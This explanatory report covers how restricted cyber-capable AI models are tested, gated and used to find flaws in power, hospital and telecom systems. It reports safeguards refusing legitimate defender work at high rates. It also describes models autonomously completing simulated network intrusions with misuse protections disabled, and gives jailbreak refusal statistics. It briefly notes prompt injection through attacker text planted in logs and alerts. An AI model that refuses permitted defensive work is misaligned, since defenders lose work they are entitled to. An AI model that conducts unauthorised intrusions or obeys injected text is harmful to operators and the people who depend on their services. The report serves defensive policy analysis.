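# Restricted cyber-capable AI models in power utilities, hospitals and telecoms: the risks and how they are assessed

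## What does it mean to put a restricted cyber-capable model inside an essential service?

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws, or carry out many steps of a network intrusion, with little human help. Since April 2026, developers have restricted access to some of these models, or to their less filtered versions, by releasing them only to organisations that the developer or a government has approved. Some of these organisations run essential services, meaning services whose loss quickly harms many people. This report covers three of these services: electricity, hospital care and telecommunications. The operator is the utility, hospital group or network company that runs the service.

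Operators want the models for defence. Their systems contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or configuration that an attacker can exploit. If a model finds one early, staff have time to install a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. Developers restrict access to the models because the same skill would be just as useful to an intruder. The risk to an operator of using one depends on what the model can do and what it can reach, and what it can reach depends mostly on how the operator arranges its computers.

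### IT, OT and the Purdue model

Information technology (IT) is the computers and networks that handle an organisation's data and business, such as email, billing and patient records. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the breakers in a substation or the ventilation in an operating theatre. A fault in OT can injure someone directly, while a fault in IT leads, at least at first, to lost data, money or time. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses "safety" only for physical safety and "security" for the protection of information and information systems.

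In practice the two connect, because managers want figures from the plant and engineers want to see the plant from their desks. The Purdue model, the usual way to describe the layers between them, ranks industrial systems from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The table uses a single gas turbine to illustrate the levels. Its last column gives the uses of AI that the agencies list, some established and some only potential.

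| Level | What sits there | Example at a power company | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and devices that touch the physical process | The valve that feeds fuel to the turbine | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers that regulate the process automatically | The controller that moves the valve to hold the turbine's speed | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or help keep a safe state |
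| 2 | Supervision of one process | The control-room screen for that turbine | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | The database that stores readings from every turbine at the station | Forecasts of maintenance needs, advice to plant staff |
| 4 | Business systems | The work-order system of the maintenance planners | Language models and agents for business processes, threat detection (levels 4 and 5 together) |
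| 5 | The company-wide network | Customer billing and email | As for level 4 |

The agencies place predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models mainly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from OT. Restricted cyber-capable models are large language models. The guidance dates from December 2025, before the first restricted releases, so it describes AI in general. The distinction is still useful, because a power station that "uses AI" in its control room is probably running a small model that flags a hot bearing, and that model has almost nothing in common with one that can break into a network.

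### What makes a model cyber-capable

A model can be cyber-capable without being built specially for hacking. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's announcement of its restricted-access programme, attributes the cyber skill of its model Claude Mythos Preview to general ability with code, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. This skill matters more when the model works as an agent, meaning that it has tools that let it take actions over many steps as well as answer questions.

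The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses cyber ranges to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A range is a simulated network with machines, services and vulnerabilities that an attacker must work through in sequence. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of an entire corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

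The May results, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, were higher again. A newer version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. For an operator, the new checkpoint matters as much as the score, because a model can become markedly more capable while its name stays the same.

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", resembles an essential service more closely than the first. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the IT part of the network, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with operational technology. In May the newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

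Both ranges were easy targets in some respects, because the attacker started with access to the network, no defenders responded, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

That conclusion no longer describes the best models. The newest result, dated 1 December, is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). "Zero Energy" simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way through it. The defences included automated protection on individual machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in all 12 runs it completed, and its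 GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI got this result with the models' protections against misuse disabled and nobody watching the network for intruders. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.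 He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British enterprise networks on their own. Enterprise networks are IT networks, and Zero Energy has an office and a research department but no plant, so the result does not show how the same models would perform against the lower Purdue levels.

OpenAI had reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra three months earlier by a different route. The company grades its models on a scale of its own, the Preparedness Framework, whose cybersecurity levels include "High" and, above it, "Critical". On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out the upper level for Astra. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it made Astra the first model to receive the designation. Either of two conditions is enough:

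- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from beginning to end when it has only a broad goal to work from.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models build exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that material from the benchmark had contaminated the result, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

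This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and the evidence in *Path to Astra* is about browsers and operating systems. "Critical" refers to a level of capability, not to critical infrastructure. Nothing in the announcement shows Astra attacking a turbine controller, but control-room workstations commonly run ordinary operating systems, so the evidence is still relevant to utilities. Zero Energy has since provided a partial outside check on the second condition. The models were given only a goal and devised new techniques to reach it, though in a simulation with no human opposition.

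### Misuse safeguards and the approved versions

Misuse safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block harmful cyber requests. OpenAI uses several layers for Astra. Training teaches the model to refuse, separate classifiers screen what passes through the system, and the company looks for abuse afterwards. On OpenAI's set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which try to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. (The company plans separately for an agent that takes unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved.)

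These safeguards also hinder defenders, because a request to test a flaw looks much the same whether an attacker or a defender sends it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that security staff face high refusal rates across the leading models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted OpenAI's warning that Astra's checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

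Developers have restricted access in two ways. Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from general release and offered it as a "gated research preview" to organisations it selected. OpenAI released Astra widely with its safeguards on, but restricts access to the version that refuses fewer requests. In both programmes the developer chooses the users. OpenAI reviews each application to Daybreak, its programme for defenders, on factors including the applicant's identity and intended use, and does not guarantee paying customers access. Approval comes in two tiers, Daybreak Blue for common defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing.

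Red access allows far more advanced cyber work than Blue access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with public safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the outer filters but leaves the model's trained refusals in place, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. The test covers only the most sensitive requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work.

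As of November 2026, customers in the lower tier, Blue, got Astra with its standard safeguards. Only Red customers could have the safeguards reduced, and an administrator had to switch the reduction on. A utility approved as a trusted defender may therefore be using the same Astra as everyone else, so it is worth checking which safeguards apply before assessing the risk of its "restricted" model.

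### Four placements

An operator can vary how much the same model is able to affect its systems. The rest of the discussion uses four placements, ordered by how much harm a bad output could do before a person intervened.

The first placement is offline code scanning, in which the model reads a copy of some software or configuration and reports the flaws it finds. "Offline" means away from the running system. The model usually runs on a developer's or cloud provider's servers, so the operator's code may well go off-site. A wrong answer wastes an engineer's time or leaves a vulnerability undiscovered, but the model cannot disrupt the service. Scanning OT code, such as a turbine controller's software, also counts as this placement if the model cannot reach the turbine.

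This use is the best documented. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that, after attacks on water systems, teams at US water utilities and state governments used the company's support to review code and configurations, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running. It names no utility and does not specify whether the code belonged to IT or OT, and OpenAI has a product to promote. AISI has done something comparable outside essential services. Its staff spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of its own research platform, and they found and fixed several real ones.

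When the model advises security staff, it reads live material such as alerts, logs and suspicious files, and recommends what to do. People still take every action, but they may take the wrong one on its advice or ignore a real intrusion that it dismissed. Some of the material will come from attackers, who can plant text in it for the model to treat as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra resists this much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though that does not make it immune. Daybreak Blue covers incident response and sorting vulnerabilities by urgency, and OpenAI offers essential services help with analysing suspicious activity. This placement is therefore documented as a supported use, but there is less detail about what any particular operator has done.

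In the third placement, an agent has permission to change IT systems. It might lock an account, alter a firewall rule, install a patch or run a test attack against a live server. A mistake can take down billing or patient records before anyone has read the agent's reasoning. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI's summary of joint work with the NCSC, includes automated response among the ways that AI could help defenders, and Daybreak Red permits authorised test attacks. Yet OpenAI advises customers to run security work in isolated environments without access to sensitive production systems. The developers' announcements document no clear case of this placement in an essential service. OpenAI's account of the water utilities, for example, does not establish that a model changed a live system by itself.

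In the last placement, the model acts on OT, where its errors can have physical effects. It could change a turbine's speed, open a breaker or load new software onto a controller. The nearest thing to an official proposal is an entry in a table of established and potential uses in the guidance from CISA and its partners, which gives "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems" as an example for levels 4 and 5. The entry does not mention restricted models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports that an operator has given a restricted model control of physical equipment.

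The third placement may be closer to the fourth than the list makes it look. In Cooling Tower, the route to the industrial controls ran through the IT network, and Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part in April. An agent with broad permissions on an operator's business systems is already on that route, whatever task it was given.

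## Which operators have access, and on what conditions?

Press reports connect two operators to Anthropic's restricted models: SK Telecom, a South Korean network company, and Duke Energy, one of the largest power companies in the United States. Many more organisations have access, but the developers name few of them, so the terms of the programmes are easier to establish than the participants.

### Project Glasswing

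Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, began in April 2026 with roughly 50 partners. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and described the rest only as organisations that build or maintain critical software. None of the eleven is primarily a utility, a hospital group or a telecoms operator. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants. It priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text a model processes).

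Companies that make and secure OT, along with their trade groups, complained at roundtables and listening sessions that the first round had favoured big technology and finance firms, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout*. A month earlier, a US government advisory had shown what was at stake when it described how Iranian-backed hackers disrupted industrial controls made by Rockwell Automation in several sectors.

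Nextgov/FCW relied on four anonymous people who knew of the discussions. One of them thought that the people deciding on access "weren't thinking in those terms". These accounts are good evidence that the suppliers were unhappy, but weaker evidence of why Anthropic made its choice. Two of the four also said that the suppliers were already being given access. Meanwhile, American Water, a large water utility, had discussed Mythos with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cybersecurity.

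On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries poorly represented in the first round. A successful attack on the code of any of the new partners could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

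That criterion favours suppliers over operators. A company whose control software runs in hundreds of substations meets it easily, while a regional hospital that buys nearly all its software may not, however much patients depend on the hospital. Many of the new partners were vendors, so "power" and "healthcare" in the list of industries may refer to makers of grid software and medical systems as much as to utilities and hospitals.

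Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access, but the company did not publish the requirements or a list of partners with the announcement. dpa-AFX (2026) named six organisations: Okta, Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cited the *Financial Times* as the source for NATO and ENISA. dpa-AFX gave no source for SK Telecom and did not say what the company does with the model. The telecoms magazine Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) called the addition of the communications sector significant but did not name a network company. None of these reports names a hospital.

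Some OT suppliers gained access at this point. Dragos, which sells software that protects industrial networks, joined in June and agreed to contribute its findings to Anthropic's reporting on the programme. Hitachi joined the same month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). Nozomi Networks, another OT security company, had joined by mid-July (Tarre, 2026, *Nozomi joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing on OT security*). These three companies had been excluded for between two and four months.

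### The utilities' wait

Power companies waited longer for access, although the US government had sought to help them. An executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to help critical infrastructure operators get AI security tools, and it mentioned rural hospitals and local utilities in particular, according to S&P Global. The order covered such tools in general and did not promise anyone access to Mythos. Later that month the government blocked Mythos 5, a newer model in the same line, before letting Anthropic release it to more than 100 US institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

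US power companies spent months asking the government and Anthropic for the most powerful models and got access in late summer, according to Infobae, which cited a Bloomberg report. Duke Energy and the other companies are now testing the models and building them into their cyber defences to find software flaws before attackers do. Duke's account comes from Martin Strasburger, who heads its physical and information security.

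Duke has disclosed little else. Infobae's article is largely about Mythos, but it doesn't specify which version the utilities received, how they gained access, who the other companies are, or whether any of the code they examine controls physical equipment. In August, Anthropic had widened access to Mythos 5 through security companies' products and its own vetting scheme, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The timing is consistent with the utilities gaining access this way, but neither article connects the two events.

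### The other routes

Five other programmes now offer operators, or the companies that serve them, some form of access. They differ in which model they provide and who can join.

| Programme | Who qualifies | Model | Who pays | Published security conditions | Who uses the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's state and local programme (June) | State, local, tribal and territorial governments | Public models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, through credits | Not stated | Government staff |
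| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (September) | Operators and others with few security resources | Daybreak models, tier not specified | OpenAI subsidises use | Review of applicants, hardware passkeys for individual members | Operators, or partners that serve them |
| OpenAI's government offer (September) | Verified US government bodies | Daybreak Blue, with Red on request | Government, at half price for Blue | Verification | Government staff |
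| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (three tiers since October) | Verified organisations and individuals | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | The customer | Set for each tier | Operators, or contractors with separate approval |
| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (October) | A small group of suppliers and consultancies | "Frontier" Claude models, versions not specified | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Contractors |

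The state and local programme supplies the least. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reported that smaller governments could each apply for up to $100,000 in credits, enough for 150 governments at the maximum award. The credits do not buy Mythos. Anthropic might also offer places to large local bodies, including the special districts that support power and water. By October, according to Constantin, Anthropic had given models and technical support to more than half of US states, but that figure does not show how many public utilities have a restricted model.

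OpenAI's programme is far larger. On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help, which it wants participants to use within six months. Its priority list includes water systems, electric grid operators, local governments, smaller banks and nonprofits. Hospitals are less prominent. OpenAI mentions health systems among the defenders it wants to reach. It is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a security network whose members include public hospitals, but the pilot concentrates on the public sector and water. Telecoms operators are not on the priority list, though a small one could perhaps qualify as an organisation with limited resources.

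OpenAI's $1 billion for Daybreak is credit for its own products (Help Net Security, *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*), so a utility cannot use it to hire anyone. That matters because many operators lack staff who understand how to protect physical systems (Axios, *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*). OpenAI has not disclosed how many organisations are in the pilot's first group. It reported that utilities serving more than half of the US population attended a meeting in the week of the launch, but this does not mean that those utilities have access.

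OpenAI warns on its subsidy form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that an expression of interest secures neither funding nor access to a model. One public security condition, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, is that individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's scheme for vetted users of its cyber models, have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device since 1 September. Yubico, which sells such devices, does not specify what a utility's company account must do.

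A week after announcing the billion, OpenAI offered every verified US government body, from federal agencies to tribal governments, automatic approval for Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price. The agreement runs until the end of 2028, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Government defenders can also ask for Daybreak Red, at full price. A city-owned utility or a county hospital may count as a government body, though OpenAI doesn't define the term in the announcement. Blue does not relax Astra's safeguards, so the discount is worth less to a defender whose requests the model keeps refusing.

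### Anthropic's three tiers

The Cyber Verification Program has changed how access to Mythos is restricted. In April, Anthropic picked the users itself. By early December, an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a government photo ID could apply for the newest Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). How much the programme loosens the model's cyber safeguards depends on the tier.

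Defense Access, the lowest tier, covers incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Anthropic considers it suitable for most critical infrastructure operators, sets no default limit on the number of users, and aims to decide on applications within two days. An operator must attest that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (secret codes that let software call the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require a login method that resists phishing and will stop accepting long-lived keys.

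Red Team Access also lets up to 75 named users carry out authorised attacks on the organisation's own systems and develop exploits. A hospital group would need this tier before its own staff could use the model in a test attack on a live server. The group would have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and it would need background checks, company-controlled devices and controls on outgoing network traffic. Operators must supply their listing in a sector registry, and they can cite a security obligation that applies to their sector as proof of a security programme.

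Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, covers high-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids. Every applicant, even a company that runs a grid, has to show that it is authorised to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no target date for a decision. It prohibits denial-of-service attacks and physical damage even in this tier.

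Under an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), organisations that joined through Glasswing move into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models. A company that Anthropic selected in June therefore ends up in the highest tier, while a similar company that applies in December would normally start in the lowest. The October version also lists reasons for rejecting an applicant, including the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or that a government could compel the applicant to hand over access. An operator outside the United States therefore has to satisfy Anthropic about its country's laws as well as its own security.

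These published conditions are much more detailed than anything Anthropic released about Glasswing in June. Anthropic relies on operators to attest to their own controls for some conditions, but it can enforce others directly. For example, a workspace in its developer console stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements for API keys.

Customers pay for this access through their ordinary plans. Unless they have an exemption, they must also let Anthropic retain data from their use so that it can look for misuse. A utility's data could include details of flaws it has not yet fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but that option was not generally available as of early December.

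### When the contractor holds the access

Many operators rely on outside firms for security work, but an operator's approval does not cover those firms. If a hospital hires a company to test its defences with Claude, the company must apply for its own access and also get Anthropic's approval to serve customers. Under the usual arrangement, a managed service, the contractor's staff run the model and review its output. The hospital does not use the model itself and receives only the finished work.

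In October, Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. By early December, it was also considering defensive products built on the model, provided that customers could not direct the model or read its raw answers. Products that let customers write their own instructions remained unavailable.

Anthropic announced the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program on 8 October, five months after the complaints from operational technology (OT) suppliers. The programme is built around similar companies and relies entirely on contractors. Anthropic is providing models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect OT (Anthropic, 2026). The eleven founding partners include Dragos, Nozomi, Hitachi, Rockwell Automation and consultancies such as Deloitte and PwC. They will use these resources to find and fix vulnerabilities in their customers' systems, according to *Anthropic's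 new plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026).

Anthropic is starting with a small group to learn which methods work. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that the company has also offered models and technical support directly to large operators, for tasks ranging from scanning code to running test attacks, but did not name the operators. Sabin found that Anthropic had not said whether the programme's partners get the models free or who pays for the computing.

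Smaller security firms are also gaining access. Centrii, which protects renewable energy sites, announced in November that Anthropic had approved it to use Mythos, according to Infobae. A wind farm operator that hires such a firm may benefit from a restricted model without applying for access itself. The operator would have to ask the firm which version it uses and with which safeguards.

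## What are the models used for, and why do repairs lag behind findings?

Operators and their suppliers use the restricted models mainly to find software flaws before attackers do. A flaw remains a risk until someone repairs it on the equipment that contains it, which takes six steps after the scan. The models have sped up the scan far more than those steps. In June, Anthropic identified verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck in cybersecurity.

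### From the scan to the repair

A member of staff selects source code for the model to scan. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the company's scanning product traces how data moves through a program and how its parts interact. Many older scanners instead look for known patterns of bad code. For each suspected flaw, the model rates its confidence that the flaw is real and the flaw's severity, and describes the likely impact and how to reproduce it. Scanning requires the source code, but a hospital that buys its software usually has only the finished product, so this step falls largely to its suppliers.

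Scanning does not always require a restricted model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that Anthropic lets its public models look for vulnerabilities in source code the user owns. Anthropic considers the public models worse than Mythos Preview at finding the most sophisticated flaws and at exploiting them.

Reproducing a flaw means triggering it deliberately to prove that it exists. The model can supply instructions and sometimes a working exploit, but someone has to test these and confirm the result. Anthropic has done this on a large scale with open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which many commercial products contain. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic's own staff, reproduces a finding before reporting it to the people who maintain the code. By 22 May, these reviewers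 had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in severity, and 1,587 of them (90.6%) were real.

Only 1,094 of the 1,752 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating. The model was much better at recognising flaws than at judging their severity. This is unsurprising, because severity depends on where the software runs, which the source code doesn't always reveal. The same flaw may be an emergency in a program that faces the internet and a nuisance in one that only an administrator can reach. At an operator, the people who know the plant or the hospital have to judge severity.

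The finder then checks that no fix exists and tells the supplier privately. The model can draft the report, but people choose whom to contact, answer questions and agree on a publication date. By convention, the supplier gets 90 days before the finder makes the flaw public. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company sees other finders rediscovering the same flaws more often, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for months. For flaws in critical infrastructure, it will negotiate a separate timetable with the supplier.

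Many Glasswing partners now use the model to write patches. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the scanning product drafts a fix for each validated finding, but a person must approve it before release. Customers used the product with a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers fixing their own code. In open-source projects, where volunteers do much of the work, high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, a figure that necessarily excludes flaws nobody has patched.

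Staff then test whether the patch closes the hole and whether everything else still works. A model can help with the security test by repeating the original attack, but how much attack simulation it will do depends on the operator's access. Help Net Security reported a benchmark of multistage attacks in which safeguards blocked Claude Opus 5.5 in 46 of 50 trials under Defense Access, the tier meant for most operators, and in none under Red Team Access. To check for side effects, staff need a copy of the equipment or a very good simulation, and someone who knows how the process should behave.

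Installation depends most on the operator's own staff, who have to choose a time, restart the equipment and be ready to restore the old version. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. A flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, shows how patching can remain incomplete. The flaw would let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library now has a patch, but a manufacturer that built the old version into its product still has to issue its own update, and the owner of each device has to install it.

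### The published totals

Anthropic has published several counts of flaws, which cover different software and different stages of this process.

| Date of count | Software | Flaws found | Reviewed by people | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Glasswing partners' own | Over 10,000, all high or critical | Not stated | Not stated |
| 22 May | Open-source projects | 23,019 candidates of all severities | 1,752 rated high or critical | 75 of 530 high or critical flaws reported |
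| 6 October | Glasswing partners' own (April to July) | At least 129,000 "verified" | By the partners, on their own reports | Over 9,300 patches, apparently including open source |
| 2 November | Open-source projects | 37,966 candidates of all severities | 6,376 | 629 |

Anthropic repeated the first total in early June, when it was still current. The company gave only examples and aggregate figures because it said describing unpatched flaws would endanger users. Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

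The figure of 129,000 flaws also comes from Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* attributes it to the company's 6 October statement, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500, and over 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. According to Infobae, the renewable-energy security firm Centrii repeated the figure in November, but it was citing Anthropic, so its announcement adds no independent evidence.

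"Verified" means different things in these counts. For open-source findings, Anthropic (2026) defines a true positive as a finding that an outside firm reviewed and confirmed as real, including duplicates and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the partners' figure comes from a survey with 33 reports, and organisations sorted their findings in different ways. In that survey, "verified" probably means that each partner, or a firm it worked with, judged the partner's findings to be real.

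Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, because the survey covered only some partners. This estimate assumes the other partners found about as much, but those with the most to report may have been the most likely to reply.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one vulnerability, partners and maintainers had repaired about 7% of the combined total. The real share could be higher, because one patch can fix several vulnerabilities and partners may not have reported every repair.

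Outsiders can check the open-source figures more easily because Anthropic publishes a dashboard and a ledger of individual findings. The harshest reading of these figures is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. It reports that of 37,966 findings, only 217 were marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September. Poireault (2026) reported the same count in the trade press, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

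VulnCheck's count is too low. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 findings as patched. The dashboard includes every case where a fix followed the report, even if the maintainer never replied, while VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed". The comparison with 37,966 is also misleading, because that number includes everything the model suspected, and most maintainers cannot repair flaws that have not been reported to them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had patched about 12% of them.

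Twelve per cent is still low. In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the shortage of patches: the 90-day window had barely begun, some fixes appear without a public notice, and maintainers were already overloaded. The first no longer explains the older reports. According to Help Net Security, in November Anthropic was still holding high- and critical-severity reports that it had filed more than 90 days earlier, past its own deadline. In October, Anthropic judged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

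Critics also doubted the findings themselves. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the May data "fishy" and complained that Anthropic expected people to take it on trust. The ledger partly meets this objection. For each finding, Anthropic first publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description, and later the description itself. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the description has not changed. This shows when Anthropic recorded a flaw, but not whether the flaw matters. Cornelißen points out that the ledger omits partners' findings in their own software, so it cannot be used to check the 129,000.

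### Reports that nobody has reviewed

Human review slowed Anthropic's programme too. By October, its models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). VulnCheck had estimated in June that working through the first 23,000 would take about 2.4 years at the initial pace.

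On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports directly to maintainers who sign up, without human review, so the maintainers have to check every finding themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* presents the service as a fast track for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers can pause the service or leave it, and unreviewed findings have no mandatory disclosure deadline.

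The evidence on the quality of these reports is mixed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reported that professional testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. By Anthropic's account, 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, found the reports, including the raw model output, as good as those from people and sometimes better.

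Results were worse for curl, a data transfer tool that many other programs use. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck took these figures from a LinkedIn post by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, which Cornelißen could not view. The two results may differ partly because a project's maintainers apply their own rules about what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic acknowledges that the scanner can get those rules wrong and overstate severity.

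Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help get flaws fixed, though the evidence is slight. By his own account, Cornelißen's very small AI-assisted scanning programme checks each finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 open-source projects. Like Anthropic, he concludes that checking takes time and limits how many flaws anyone can report.

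An operator depends on these maintainers because the products it buys contain their code, though it may not know who they are. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The money may give maintainers more time to write fixes, but those fixes must still be installed on a utility's equipment.

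### Why operational technology takes longer

Dragos used Mythos Preview to look for unknown vulnerabilities in its own OT security products. It also wanted to learn how well such models handle OT software, because most AI tools for finding flaws were developed and tested on IT systems. The company said the model supplements its established research rather than replacing it. Its announcement included no results.

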